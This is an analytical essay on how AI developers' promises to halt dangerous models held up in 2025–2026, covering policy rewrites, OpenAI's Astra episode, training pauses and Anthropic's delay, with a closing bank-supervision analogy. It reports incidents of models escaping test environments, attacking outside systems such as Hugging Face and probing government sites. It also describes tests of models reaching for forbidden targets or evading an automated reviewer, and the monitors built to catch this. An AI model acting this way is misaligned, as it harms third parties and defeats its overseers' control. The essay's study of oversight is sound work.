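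By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set two alternative conditions for its duties to delay. Either a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress had to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally grew ninefold each year, doubling the speed of progress would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic said it would not count cases where AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes. That fits its aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing much of the research before the duties to delay apply.

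The other revisions between April and July were mixed. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Another changed the threshold for new biological weapons. A model now had to substitute for scarce world-leading experts, rather than significantly help an attacker, but the required scale of harm was lowered to that of COVID-19. Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This states an intention but doesn't require the company to pause, which it was already free to do.

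### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

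The company also argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers could end up ahead. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Critics charge that Anthropic abandoned its central promise just as keeping it might have become expensive. On a literal reading, Anthropic didn't break the promise, because version 1.0 allowed the board to change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic didn't say in February 2026 that any model then required a pause. But version 1.0 also said to expect mostly incremental changes, and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. Competition between AI companies is not that kind of emergency, and it already existed in 2023. Somebody who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the pause commitment therefore has a fair complaint. The complaint is weaker for somebody who joined in 2025, because the footnote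 about rivals had been public since October 2024.

The three reasons also don't support the change equally well. Version 2.0 had already solved the problem of ambiguity, at least for decisions inside the company, by treating a model as dangerous unless Anthropic could show otherwise, and Anthropic says it did this. Ambiguity did weaken its ability to persuade other companies and governments, which is a reason to expect less help from them but not, by itself, a reason to drop the promise to pause. The impossibility of some safeguards isn't a sufficient reason either. Version 1.0 promised a pause if safeguards lagged behind, and warned that complying might take research breakthroughs. Impossible safeguards would make the pause very long, and so very costly. The case for version 3.0 therefore depends mainly on the argument that a long pause by one company would do little good or even make things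 worse.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a flexible policy the company will follow is better than a rigid one it will ignore. This has some merit, because a company that can't accept a halt can judge the threshold or the safeguards leniently instead of openly breaking its word. Anthropic says it considered defining the higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. If the realistic alternative was a promise that looked strict and meant little, version 3.0 at least makes the company's position clear to the public.

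Anthropic had options between an unlimited pause and no general duty to pause. It could have promised a pause of fixed length, such as three months, after which the board would have to vote publicly to continue. It could also have kept the old rule for release and dropped it only for training, since withholding a model from customers sets research back less than halting training does. Either option would have limited the disadvantage of acting alone while keeping a duty that outsiders could check.

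Anthropic's own account of the earlier policy also counts against the rewrite. Anthropic says the binding rule pushed it to build better safeguards, including classifiers (separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers). Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. Anthropic hopes its roadmap will create the same internal pressure, but a team that misses a public goal only has to report the failure, whereas missing an ASL-3 requirement could hold up a model. Version 3.0 is therefore probably less effective at changing what Anthropic does, although it is more honest about what the company will do.

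### OpenAI's halt clause

Under its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards (OpenAI, 2023). It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. It could develop a model further only if that risk was high or lower, except for work that made the model safer. It also had to have enough safeguards ready by the time a model reached critical risk.

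The April 2025 version replaced the four ratings with the High and Critical thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to release the model. This version also contains the instruction, described earlier, to "halt further development".

OpenAI's instruction to halt is clearer than in 2023, but the condition for ending the halt is vaguer. OpenAI used to have to bring its own rating of the remaining risk down to a named level, and now it has to judge that the risk is sufficiently small. The loosening is small in practice, because the company made the judgment in both cases.

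The larger change, explained in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, was the clause about rivals described earlier. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, but only to "a level more protective" than the rival's. The clause concerns safeguards rather than halts, but a lower requirement could also shorten a halt at Critical, which lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

This clause requires more of OpenAI than the footnote in version 2.0 required of Anthropic, which could have lowered its safeguards without keeping them stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's version 3.0 weakens the commitment more than either. Under the older clauses, the company had a general duty and was exempt only if it could show that a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, the duty begins only when there is strong evidence that rivals are far behind or careful.

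It is not clear whether OpenAI has published the rewrite it announced in August 2026. The company said it would "evolve" the framework to cover both training and deployment, and Axios noted that most of the document dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI still assessed Astra under the existing thresholds, and at the end of that month it had not finished its rules on safety documentation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covered sandboxed research environments, monitoring of internal use, protection against misuse after release, and responses to incidents. The April 2025 halt clause still applies unless OpenAI has replaced it, and the rewrite may or may not keep a duty to halt at Critical.

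OpenAI has already adopted one narrower rule about stopping. Its monitoring system alerts staff when a model seems likely to have violated a critical security boundary during training or testing. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is closer to an automatic trigger than anything in the framework, because it has a deadline and doubt leads to a pause. But it stops only one activity, perhaps for an hour, so OpenAI gives up far less by following it than by halting a model.

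### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind loosened its policy in February 2025. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take additional precautions. In the revised version, it said only that its response "may" involve a hold. It also presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic made a similar change a year later.

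Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk level. A model reaches that level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" is in effect another competitor clause, because a model might not qualify if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

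xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, and replaced it with a finished policy in August. This was a tightening, but from a very low base. Its main limits concern behaviour rather than ability, such as how often a model answers dangerous requests that it should refuse. The company can meet a limit like this by training the model to refuse more often, however capable the model becomes.

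### Do companies rewrite their promises as thresholds approach?

Most of the important changes came shortly before a model reached a threshold, or once the company could no longer easily rule it out:

| Change | Timing | Effect on the duty to halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Seven months before it activated ASL-3 safeguards | Mixed: stricter burden of proof, but quicker substitutes for safeguards and a rival clause |
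| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Two months before | Slightly loosened |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | The same month | Loosened the security standard |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Two weeks after it said its AI research threshold was becoming harder to rule out | Removed the general duty |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | After that | Mostly clarified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sixteen months before it said Astra might be Critical | Clearer wording, loosened by the rival clause |
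| OpenAI's planned rewrite, announced August 2026 | Eleven days after it reached that conclusion about Astra | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Shortly before its models began to reach early-warning levels | Loosened |

In one respect, Anthropic's February 2026 change was not as bad as it looks in the table. If a model had crossed the threshold that Anthropic was struggling to rule out, the company would have had to write a case explaining the main risks from misaligned models and how it had dealt with them, but crossing the threshold would not by itself have required a halt. Anthropic had already promised to write similar reports for its most capable models.

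Time inconsistency would produce this pattern. In the earlier worked example, a company lost 4 in reputation and penalties if it broke its promise at the threshold. Suppose it would lose only 1 (another invented figure) by amending the promise in advance, because amending looks more responsible than breaking. If the company expects to continue either way, its expected loss from waiting is 4 multiplied by the chance that a model reaches the threshold. At a chance of 10%, that loss is 0.4, which is less than 1, so the company leaves the promise alone. At 50%, it is 2, so the company amends. The promise would tend to last while the threshold was distant and disappear when it came close, without the company ever violating its policy.

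Learning could also explain the timing. A company learns most about a threshold as its models approach it, and some 2023 rules were bound to look clumsy by 2026. The direction of the changes is better evidence. If companies were only correcting mistakes, they would sometimes find a duty to halt too weak and strengthen it. Anthropic did this when it reversed the burden of proof in 2024, and OpenAI did it in a small way with its 30-minute rule after the Hugging Face breach. But none of the three companies that loosened their policies has committed to a longer halt or made one harder to end, and all three have made their duties depend more on what rivals do. Learning probably explains many of the technical revisions, but what a company would lose by halting while its rivals continued better explains the competitor clauses.

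## What did developers do when their models reached the thresholds?

Developers usually had safeguards ready and released the model without halting anything. The exception came in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of a promise to halt, but OpenAI was already pausing some training after a security incident, so the threshold's effect is hard to isolate. The longest training halt that OpenAI or Anthropic has announced, Anthropic's in November, was unrelated to any threshold.

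### The first crossings stopped nothing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which its policy required for models that could substantially help someone make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, and under its policy that was enough to require the safeguards. They were ready on launch day, so the policy didn't require Anthropic to stop.

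OpenAI twice warned that its models were approaching its High threshold, then released a model it treated as High. In June 2025 it gave the warning for biology and described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as its first High model in biology. In December it gave a similar warning about cyberattacks, which Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported along with OpenAI's plans for an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

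In all of these cases, the threshold worked as a deadline for safeguards. An if-then commitment should work this way when things go well, because a company that prepares for a threshold in advance never needs to halt. However, a company could also delay declaring that its model had crossed the threshold until the safeguards were finished, and outsiders would see the same announcement either way.

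Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations in 2026. The company chose to do this; its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In June it released a safer version of Mythos. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

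The US government then imposed a stricter halt than either company had chosen. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, so OpenAI had to postpone its general release and limit what different groups of users could do with it. So before OpenAI had any results from Astra, it knew that the government might hold back a model with strong hacking abilities whatever the company decided.

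### Astra from July to September 2026

OpenAI slowed down after an accident in July, when one of its unreleased models got out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, including some of Astra's training.

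Astra had no part in that attack, but it soon gave OpenAI a separate reason to worry. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had only reached High. When OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day, it described several steps:

- It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.
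- It began monitoring all work in which Astra acts as an agent, including training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.
- It expanded the testing of its safeguards before any release.
- It planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of a model because of the model's hacking abilities.

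On 18 August OpenAI revealed the two-week training pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It planned to release the model "soon", but to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first and then to approved defenders. By November, customers could use a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest on the market.

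### The evidence OpenAI relied on

OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

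OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though the definition refers to "many" well-defended systems and these published examples cover one browser and one operating system. To avoid or delay this, it could have argued that two was not many, or ordered another month of research. The declaration counts against the worry that a developer will always read a vague threshold in its own favour, although by 1 September OpenAI had its safeguards in place and could declare the model Critical without having to stop again.

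The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release is less complete. OpenAI considered the danger that attackers would use the model and the danger that the model would do something unauthorised by itself.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse attackers more reliably. In a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent of each other, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. The real chance of a successful attack should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to catch dangerous requests, restricts accounts that look risky, and investigates misuse afterwards. The most important figure for release is how often an attacker would get past all of these layers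 together, and OpenAI did not publish it.

It ran tests for unauthorised action modelled on the July incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting but forbidden targets nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had just blocked one of its actions.

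The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck, but a score of zero doesn't mean the risk is zero. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, for example, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of passing them all. A model might also behave better in a test than in real work. Besides testing the model, OpenAI added monitors that can stop Astra automatically if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

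OpenAI also tested its older safeguards against the July incident and concluded that those it used for public products would have prevented it. This is more reassuring about releasing Astra than about developing it, because the July model was running inside the company without those safeguards.

### Did OpenAI follow its own policy?

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the requirement began to apply.

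If the required halt began only when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, it would have lasted no time, because OpenAI announced that conclusion on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient. The policy would then not have required any of the stoppages in August.

If the duty began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical, the company did not fully halt. It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, and continued the rest along with smaller training runs. But the policy allows development to continue once OpenAI has *specified* the necessary safeguards, and it had at least begun to do that on 7 August. Axios described the slowdown as required by the framework, which suggests that OpenAI was already treating the duty as in force.

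OpenAI therefore probably kept its promise as written, partly because the promise was easy to keep. A stricter policy would have required the company to finish installing the safeguards and have someone else check them before continuing any work on Astra.

The restart on 28 August is harder to assess. OpenAI had held back the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, while it set higher standards for the training environment. Those versions could be more capable than the model OpenAI had just finished testing, so safeguards that are sufficient for Astra might not be enough for them. OpenAI would find out only by testing them during or after training. The framework has the same general weakness, because it requires protections during development once a model is Critical, but the model may have had the dangerous ability for days or weeks before a test detects it.

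OpenAI's three announcements about Astra did not name the people who made these decisions or any outside body that agreed with them. In August, OpenAI had planned to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing, but on 1 September it reported no verdict from them. It put off giving further details of its own tests until the launch.

### Did the threshold cause the pause?

The best-known part of the slowdown, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, was mainly a response to the July incident. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so if it lasted a full two weeks, it had begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its infrastructure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also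 traced the slowdown to the model that escaped in July.

OpenAI gave a broader explanation at the time, citing the incident, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research as reasons for slowing down. It also told Axios that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Both accounts can be true, because the August slowdown included several separate halts with different causes.

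The threshold clearly caused some of these measures. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and delayed the release. After the incident, it had begun to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools. On 7 August it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI also applied the strictest level of security to its workloads, though it applied the same level to all its other cyber-related work.

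OpenAI probably put its largest run on hold because of both the July incident and the result from Astra. Either alone would have been a reason to secure the run, since a smaller run had gone wrong in July and the largest one would train a model more capable than Astra. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave another possible reason when he said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

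If OpenAI had rated Astra only High, it would very likely have paused reinforcement learning for two weeks anyway. Without the July incident, it would probably still have paused some work on Astra, but nobody can say how much. OpenAI had already learned from the incident what could go wrong, and its engineers had started on the stronger security that Astra turned out to need. Without that head start, the company would have needed a longer halt or been more tempted to skip it.

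### What the August halts cost

OpenAI put no dollar figure on the "great cost and delays" it reported, but it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unlike the expense of a pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does.

OpenAI slowed down while it was under financial and competitive pressure. The Chinese business journalist 刘 (Liu, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. This pressure gave OpenAI a strong reason not to halt, so its slowdown is some evidence of sincerity.

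But the halts cost OpenAI little revenue. At the second-quarter rate, two weeks of revenue came to about $1 billion, and OpenAI lost almost none of that because customers could keep using its existing products. Altman also said he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The delay to Astra is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a release date. It cleared the model for release 25 days after its first warning, but would have spent some of those days on testing anyway.

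Liu also collected doubts from online commenters. Some pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had met its new security standards. Others suspected marketing, or thought that companies might use "paused for safety" to explain away training runs that were going badly. The pause could work as marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. However, the July attack was real and had outside victims, so OpenAI had a genuine security problem to fix. The theory about bad training runs is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't tell whether a company paused a run because it was dangerous or because it was failing.

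Axios correctly noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that both were only slowing some releases or pausing some work. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. This was not very convincing, because Anthropic had recently found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI therefore slowed down without any assurance that Anthropic would do the same. According to the argument about careless rivals, a company won't do that, but OpenAI was giving up only a few weeks.

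### OpenAI's second stop, in September

OpenAI stopped training again within a month of restarting its large run. On 20 September, one of its AI agents went beyond the limits of its test environment. The company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI considered this less serious than its earlier incidents, but still paused training, evaluation and any tool-using work with its latest generation of models. ChatGPT and its service for software developers continued as normal.

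The public learned on 25 September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the two announcements together. The Beijing newspaper linked the pause to the incident of 20 September. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its agents' actions, and it didn't cite a capability threshold.

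The stop lasted about 11 days, counting from the incident. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI resumed training and internal use but barred internet access during frontier training.

This pause was shorter than the August one but broader, since it also covered evaluations and other internal work with tools. OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the incident had happened, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model within its limits. It therefore gave up a run on which it had already used computing power, whereas in August it had only postponed work. OpenAI hasn't published how large the run was, so the loss could have been small.

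The September stop is the best example so far of a monitoring alarm leading quickly to a halt. The alert reached a person within 18 minutes. But OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers only the activity that set off the alarm, so pausing a whole generation of models was a separate decision, as was restarting them.

No government was forcing OpenAI to stop. President Trump said that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. If short pauses become a routine part of training, developers will find them easier to plan and announce, but they will provide less evidence about whether a company would stop for longer.

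### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic says that neither a threshold nor an incident prompted its delay, unlike the other training halts. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

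*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the delay, because it now requires delays only in narrow circumstances, and in other cases Anthropic had promised only to "strongly consider pausing".

Anthropic also moved staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfers may matter more than the delay, because these employees won't return to building more capable models when the six weeks end. They are also stronger evidence of commitment than an announcement, because Anthropic is giving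 up work from skilled AI researchers, who are scarce and whom its rivals would like to hire.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. This resembles an automatic trigger, because the wait begins when training ends and does not depend on a test showing danger. But somebody still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and Anthropic calls the rule experimental. Amodei proposed a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for the whole industry. He can defend his own company's shorter wait by pointing out that it is acting alone. But two weeks is a short time to find a subtle problem in a new model, so the rule may be more useful for establishing the practice of waiting than for catching dangers.

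Lotz reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would use up nearly half its lead, assuming the rival kept going at full speed and Anthropic gained nothing useful from the time. The effective loss could be smaller, since much of the company's other research presumably continues.

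Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. Shareholders may have decided that a six-week delay would do little damage, or that a careful company was less likely to suffer a ruinous accident or a harsh new law. But one morning's price is weak evidence. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption could have raised the price on their own. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours, and some experts dismissed them as overblown. The rise does suggest that fear of shareholders is a poor excuse for refusing a halt of this length, but we can infer little from it about how they would react to a halt of a year.

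The delay may have been a response to criticism. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on developing such AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If this pressure caused the delay, that would support the view that reputation can restrain a developer, but it would also mean that the company might be less careful once people stopped watching.

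Amodei thinks good practices spread. In his November essay, he wrote that other companies become much more interested in a practice once a few job candidates tell them that they chose Anthropic because of it. The order of events gives this limited support, although OpenAI went first. OpenAI paused training in the summer, Anthropic said it had no need to, and three months later Anthropic delayed a model. Anthropic may already have been slowing down by then, since the Beijing newspaper reported in September that it had paused non-essential training after its own security incidents. It is too early to tell whether rivals will copy the six-week delay. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also supported limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

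### The cases together

There are very few cases, and most of the evidence comes from the companies involved. All the examples of voluntary halts here come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to stop, when to restart and how much to publish. Journalists mostly had to rely on the companies' announcements. Outsiders could confirm some surrounding facts, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the movement of Anthropic's shares, but nobody independent has publicly confirmed that the training runs stopped for as long as the companies said. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and might be able to check its delay.

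The list is also likely to be incomplete in a way that makes developers look better. A company has a reason to announce a halt, but not to announce that it considered one and decided against it, or that it interpreted a threshold in its own favor to conclude that a model hadn't crossed it.

The table lists the two-week training pause separately from the halts prompted by Astra's possible Critical rating because they had different causes. The hold on the large training run is in the Astra row, although the July incident probably contributed to it too.

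| Event | Threshold met? | What stopped | For how long | Who decided | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule it out | Nothing | – | Anthropic | Release with ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology | Nothing | – | OpenAI | Release with added safeguards |
| OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity, February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High | Nothing | – | OpenAI | Release, then stronger safeguards with each later model |
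| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No threshold for cyberattacks in Anthropic's policy | General release | Until a safer version in June | Anthropic | Wider release of the safer version |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Not the reason | All access to the models | Several weeks | US government, through export controls | Access returned |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Not the main reason; it followed the July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI | Smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
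| Astra, August 2026 | Critical: possible on 7 August, confirmed by 1 September | Release, Astra work that lacked stricter security, and the largest training run | 25 days until clearance for release; the large run restarted after 21 | OpenAI | Plans for release, with limits on advanced hacking abilities |
| OpenAI's second stop, September 2026 | No | Training, evaluation and tool-using work with the latest models | About 11 days | OpenAI | New run in place of the affected one; no internet access in frontier training |
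| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Possible extension in January; separate 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones |

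## What happened when bank supervisors were free to wait?

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far halted only for weeks at a time, so nobody knows what either would do if a halt had to be long and expensive. US bank supervisors faced similar decisions hundreds of times in the 1980s, with savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent the money to homebuyers. Supervisors often let insolvent thrifts stay open in the hope that they would recover. Some did, but the others lost so much more money that waiting roughly doubled the cost of closing them.

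### Rising interest rates and insolvent thrifts

A typical thrift made long home loans at a fixed interest rate and funded them with deposits that savers could withdraw on short notice. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve set out to reduce inflation, and the interest rate on three-month government debt rose to 16.3% by May 1981. Thrifts had to pay savers more or lose their deposits, but a homeowner who had borrowed at 8% kept paying 8%. The industry made a profit of $0.8 billion in 1980 and lost $4.6 billion in 1981, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits.

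Higher rates also made the old loans less valuable. If new loans paid much more than 8%, a buyer might offer only $80,000 for a $100,000 loan at 8%. A thrift that owed its depositors $100,000 against that loan was insolvent in practice, but it didn't have to record the loss unless it sold the loan. The figures below are too low for the early 1980s because they count only thrifts whose own books showed them to be insolvent when intangible assets were excluded.

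| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Their total assets | Reserves of the thrift insurance fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 43 | $0.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1982 | 415 | $220 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1984 | 695 | $360 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1986 | 672 | $343 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| 1988 | 508 | $297 billion | −$75 billion |

### Lower requirements and looser accounting

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised thrifts and ran their insurance fund. As losses grew, it cut the capital a thrift had to hold from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. Thrifts less than 20 years old could hold even less, so an investor with $2 million could build a thrift with $1.3 billion of assets within a year.

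The Board also let thrifts report more capital than they had. If a thrift sold a loan at a loss because interest rates had risen, it could spread the loss over ten years and list the unrecorded part as an asset.

The most important change concerned goodwill, an accounting entry for the amount by which a buyer overpays for a company's assets. Suppose a healthy thrift took over the one with the $80,000 loan and the $100,000 deposit. It paid nothing but took on a $20,000 shortfall, which it recorded as goodwill. From 1982 it could write off this goodwill over as long as 40 years, which would reduce its reported profit by $500 a year. It could also record the loan's $20,000 rise back to its full value as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. The merged thrift would report an extra $1,500 of profit each year for a decade because it had taken over an insolvent firm. By the end of 1983,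 goodwill made up 67% of the capital that thrifts reported under the Board's rules.

These changes made it harder for the Board to act later, because it could take enforcement action only on the basis of reported capital. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts were insolvent under the Board's rules. If goodwill and other intangible assets had not counted as capital, 695 would have been. The FDIC describes the Board as "trapped by its own policies", because it had to wait for a thrift to fail a capital test that the Board had made very easy to pass.

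### What the insolvent thrifts did with the extra time

An insolvent thrift's gambling can cost the insurance fund more than closing the thrift immediately. In a hypothetical example, a thrift is already $10 million short and can make a loan with a 20% chance of gaining $30 million and an 80% chance of losing $20 million. The loan loses $10 million on average, but it is worth $4 million to the owners, who end up with $20 million if it pays off and lose nothing more if it fails. The insurance fund would pay $10 million if the supervisor closed the thrift today. If the thrift makes the loan, the fund has an 80% chance of paying $30 million, or $24 million on average.

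Congress and several states made such gambles easier. In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and over the next two years it let thrifts make much riskier property loans. Thrifts could then attract large insured deposits nationwide by offering high interest rates. Between 1982 and 1985, thrifts' assets grew 56%, more than twice the rate at banks. Empire Savings in Texas grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years, and failed in March 1984.

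Many of the new loans went to property developers, and thrifts could report profits on them before anyone had repaid anything. A developer might ask for $1 million for two years. The thrift would lend $1.28 million, keep $280,000 of it to cover its fee and interest, and count the fee as income immediately. The developer paid nothing out of pocket until the loan came due, so until then a bad loan looked like a good one. A fast-growing thrift could hide its old losses by making more of these loans.

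Supervisors' forbearance towards weak thrifts also hurt sound lenders. Insolvent thrifts in Texas bid so hard for deposits that even strong banks there had to pay about half a percentage point more in interest than banks elsewhere. Some banks copied the thrifts' loose lending to keep their customers. Overbuilding in places like Texas eventually lowered the value of all lenders' property loans.

### The insurance fund runs out

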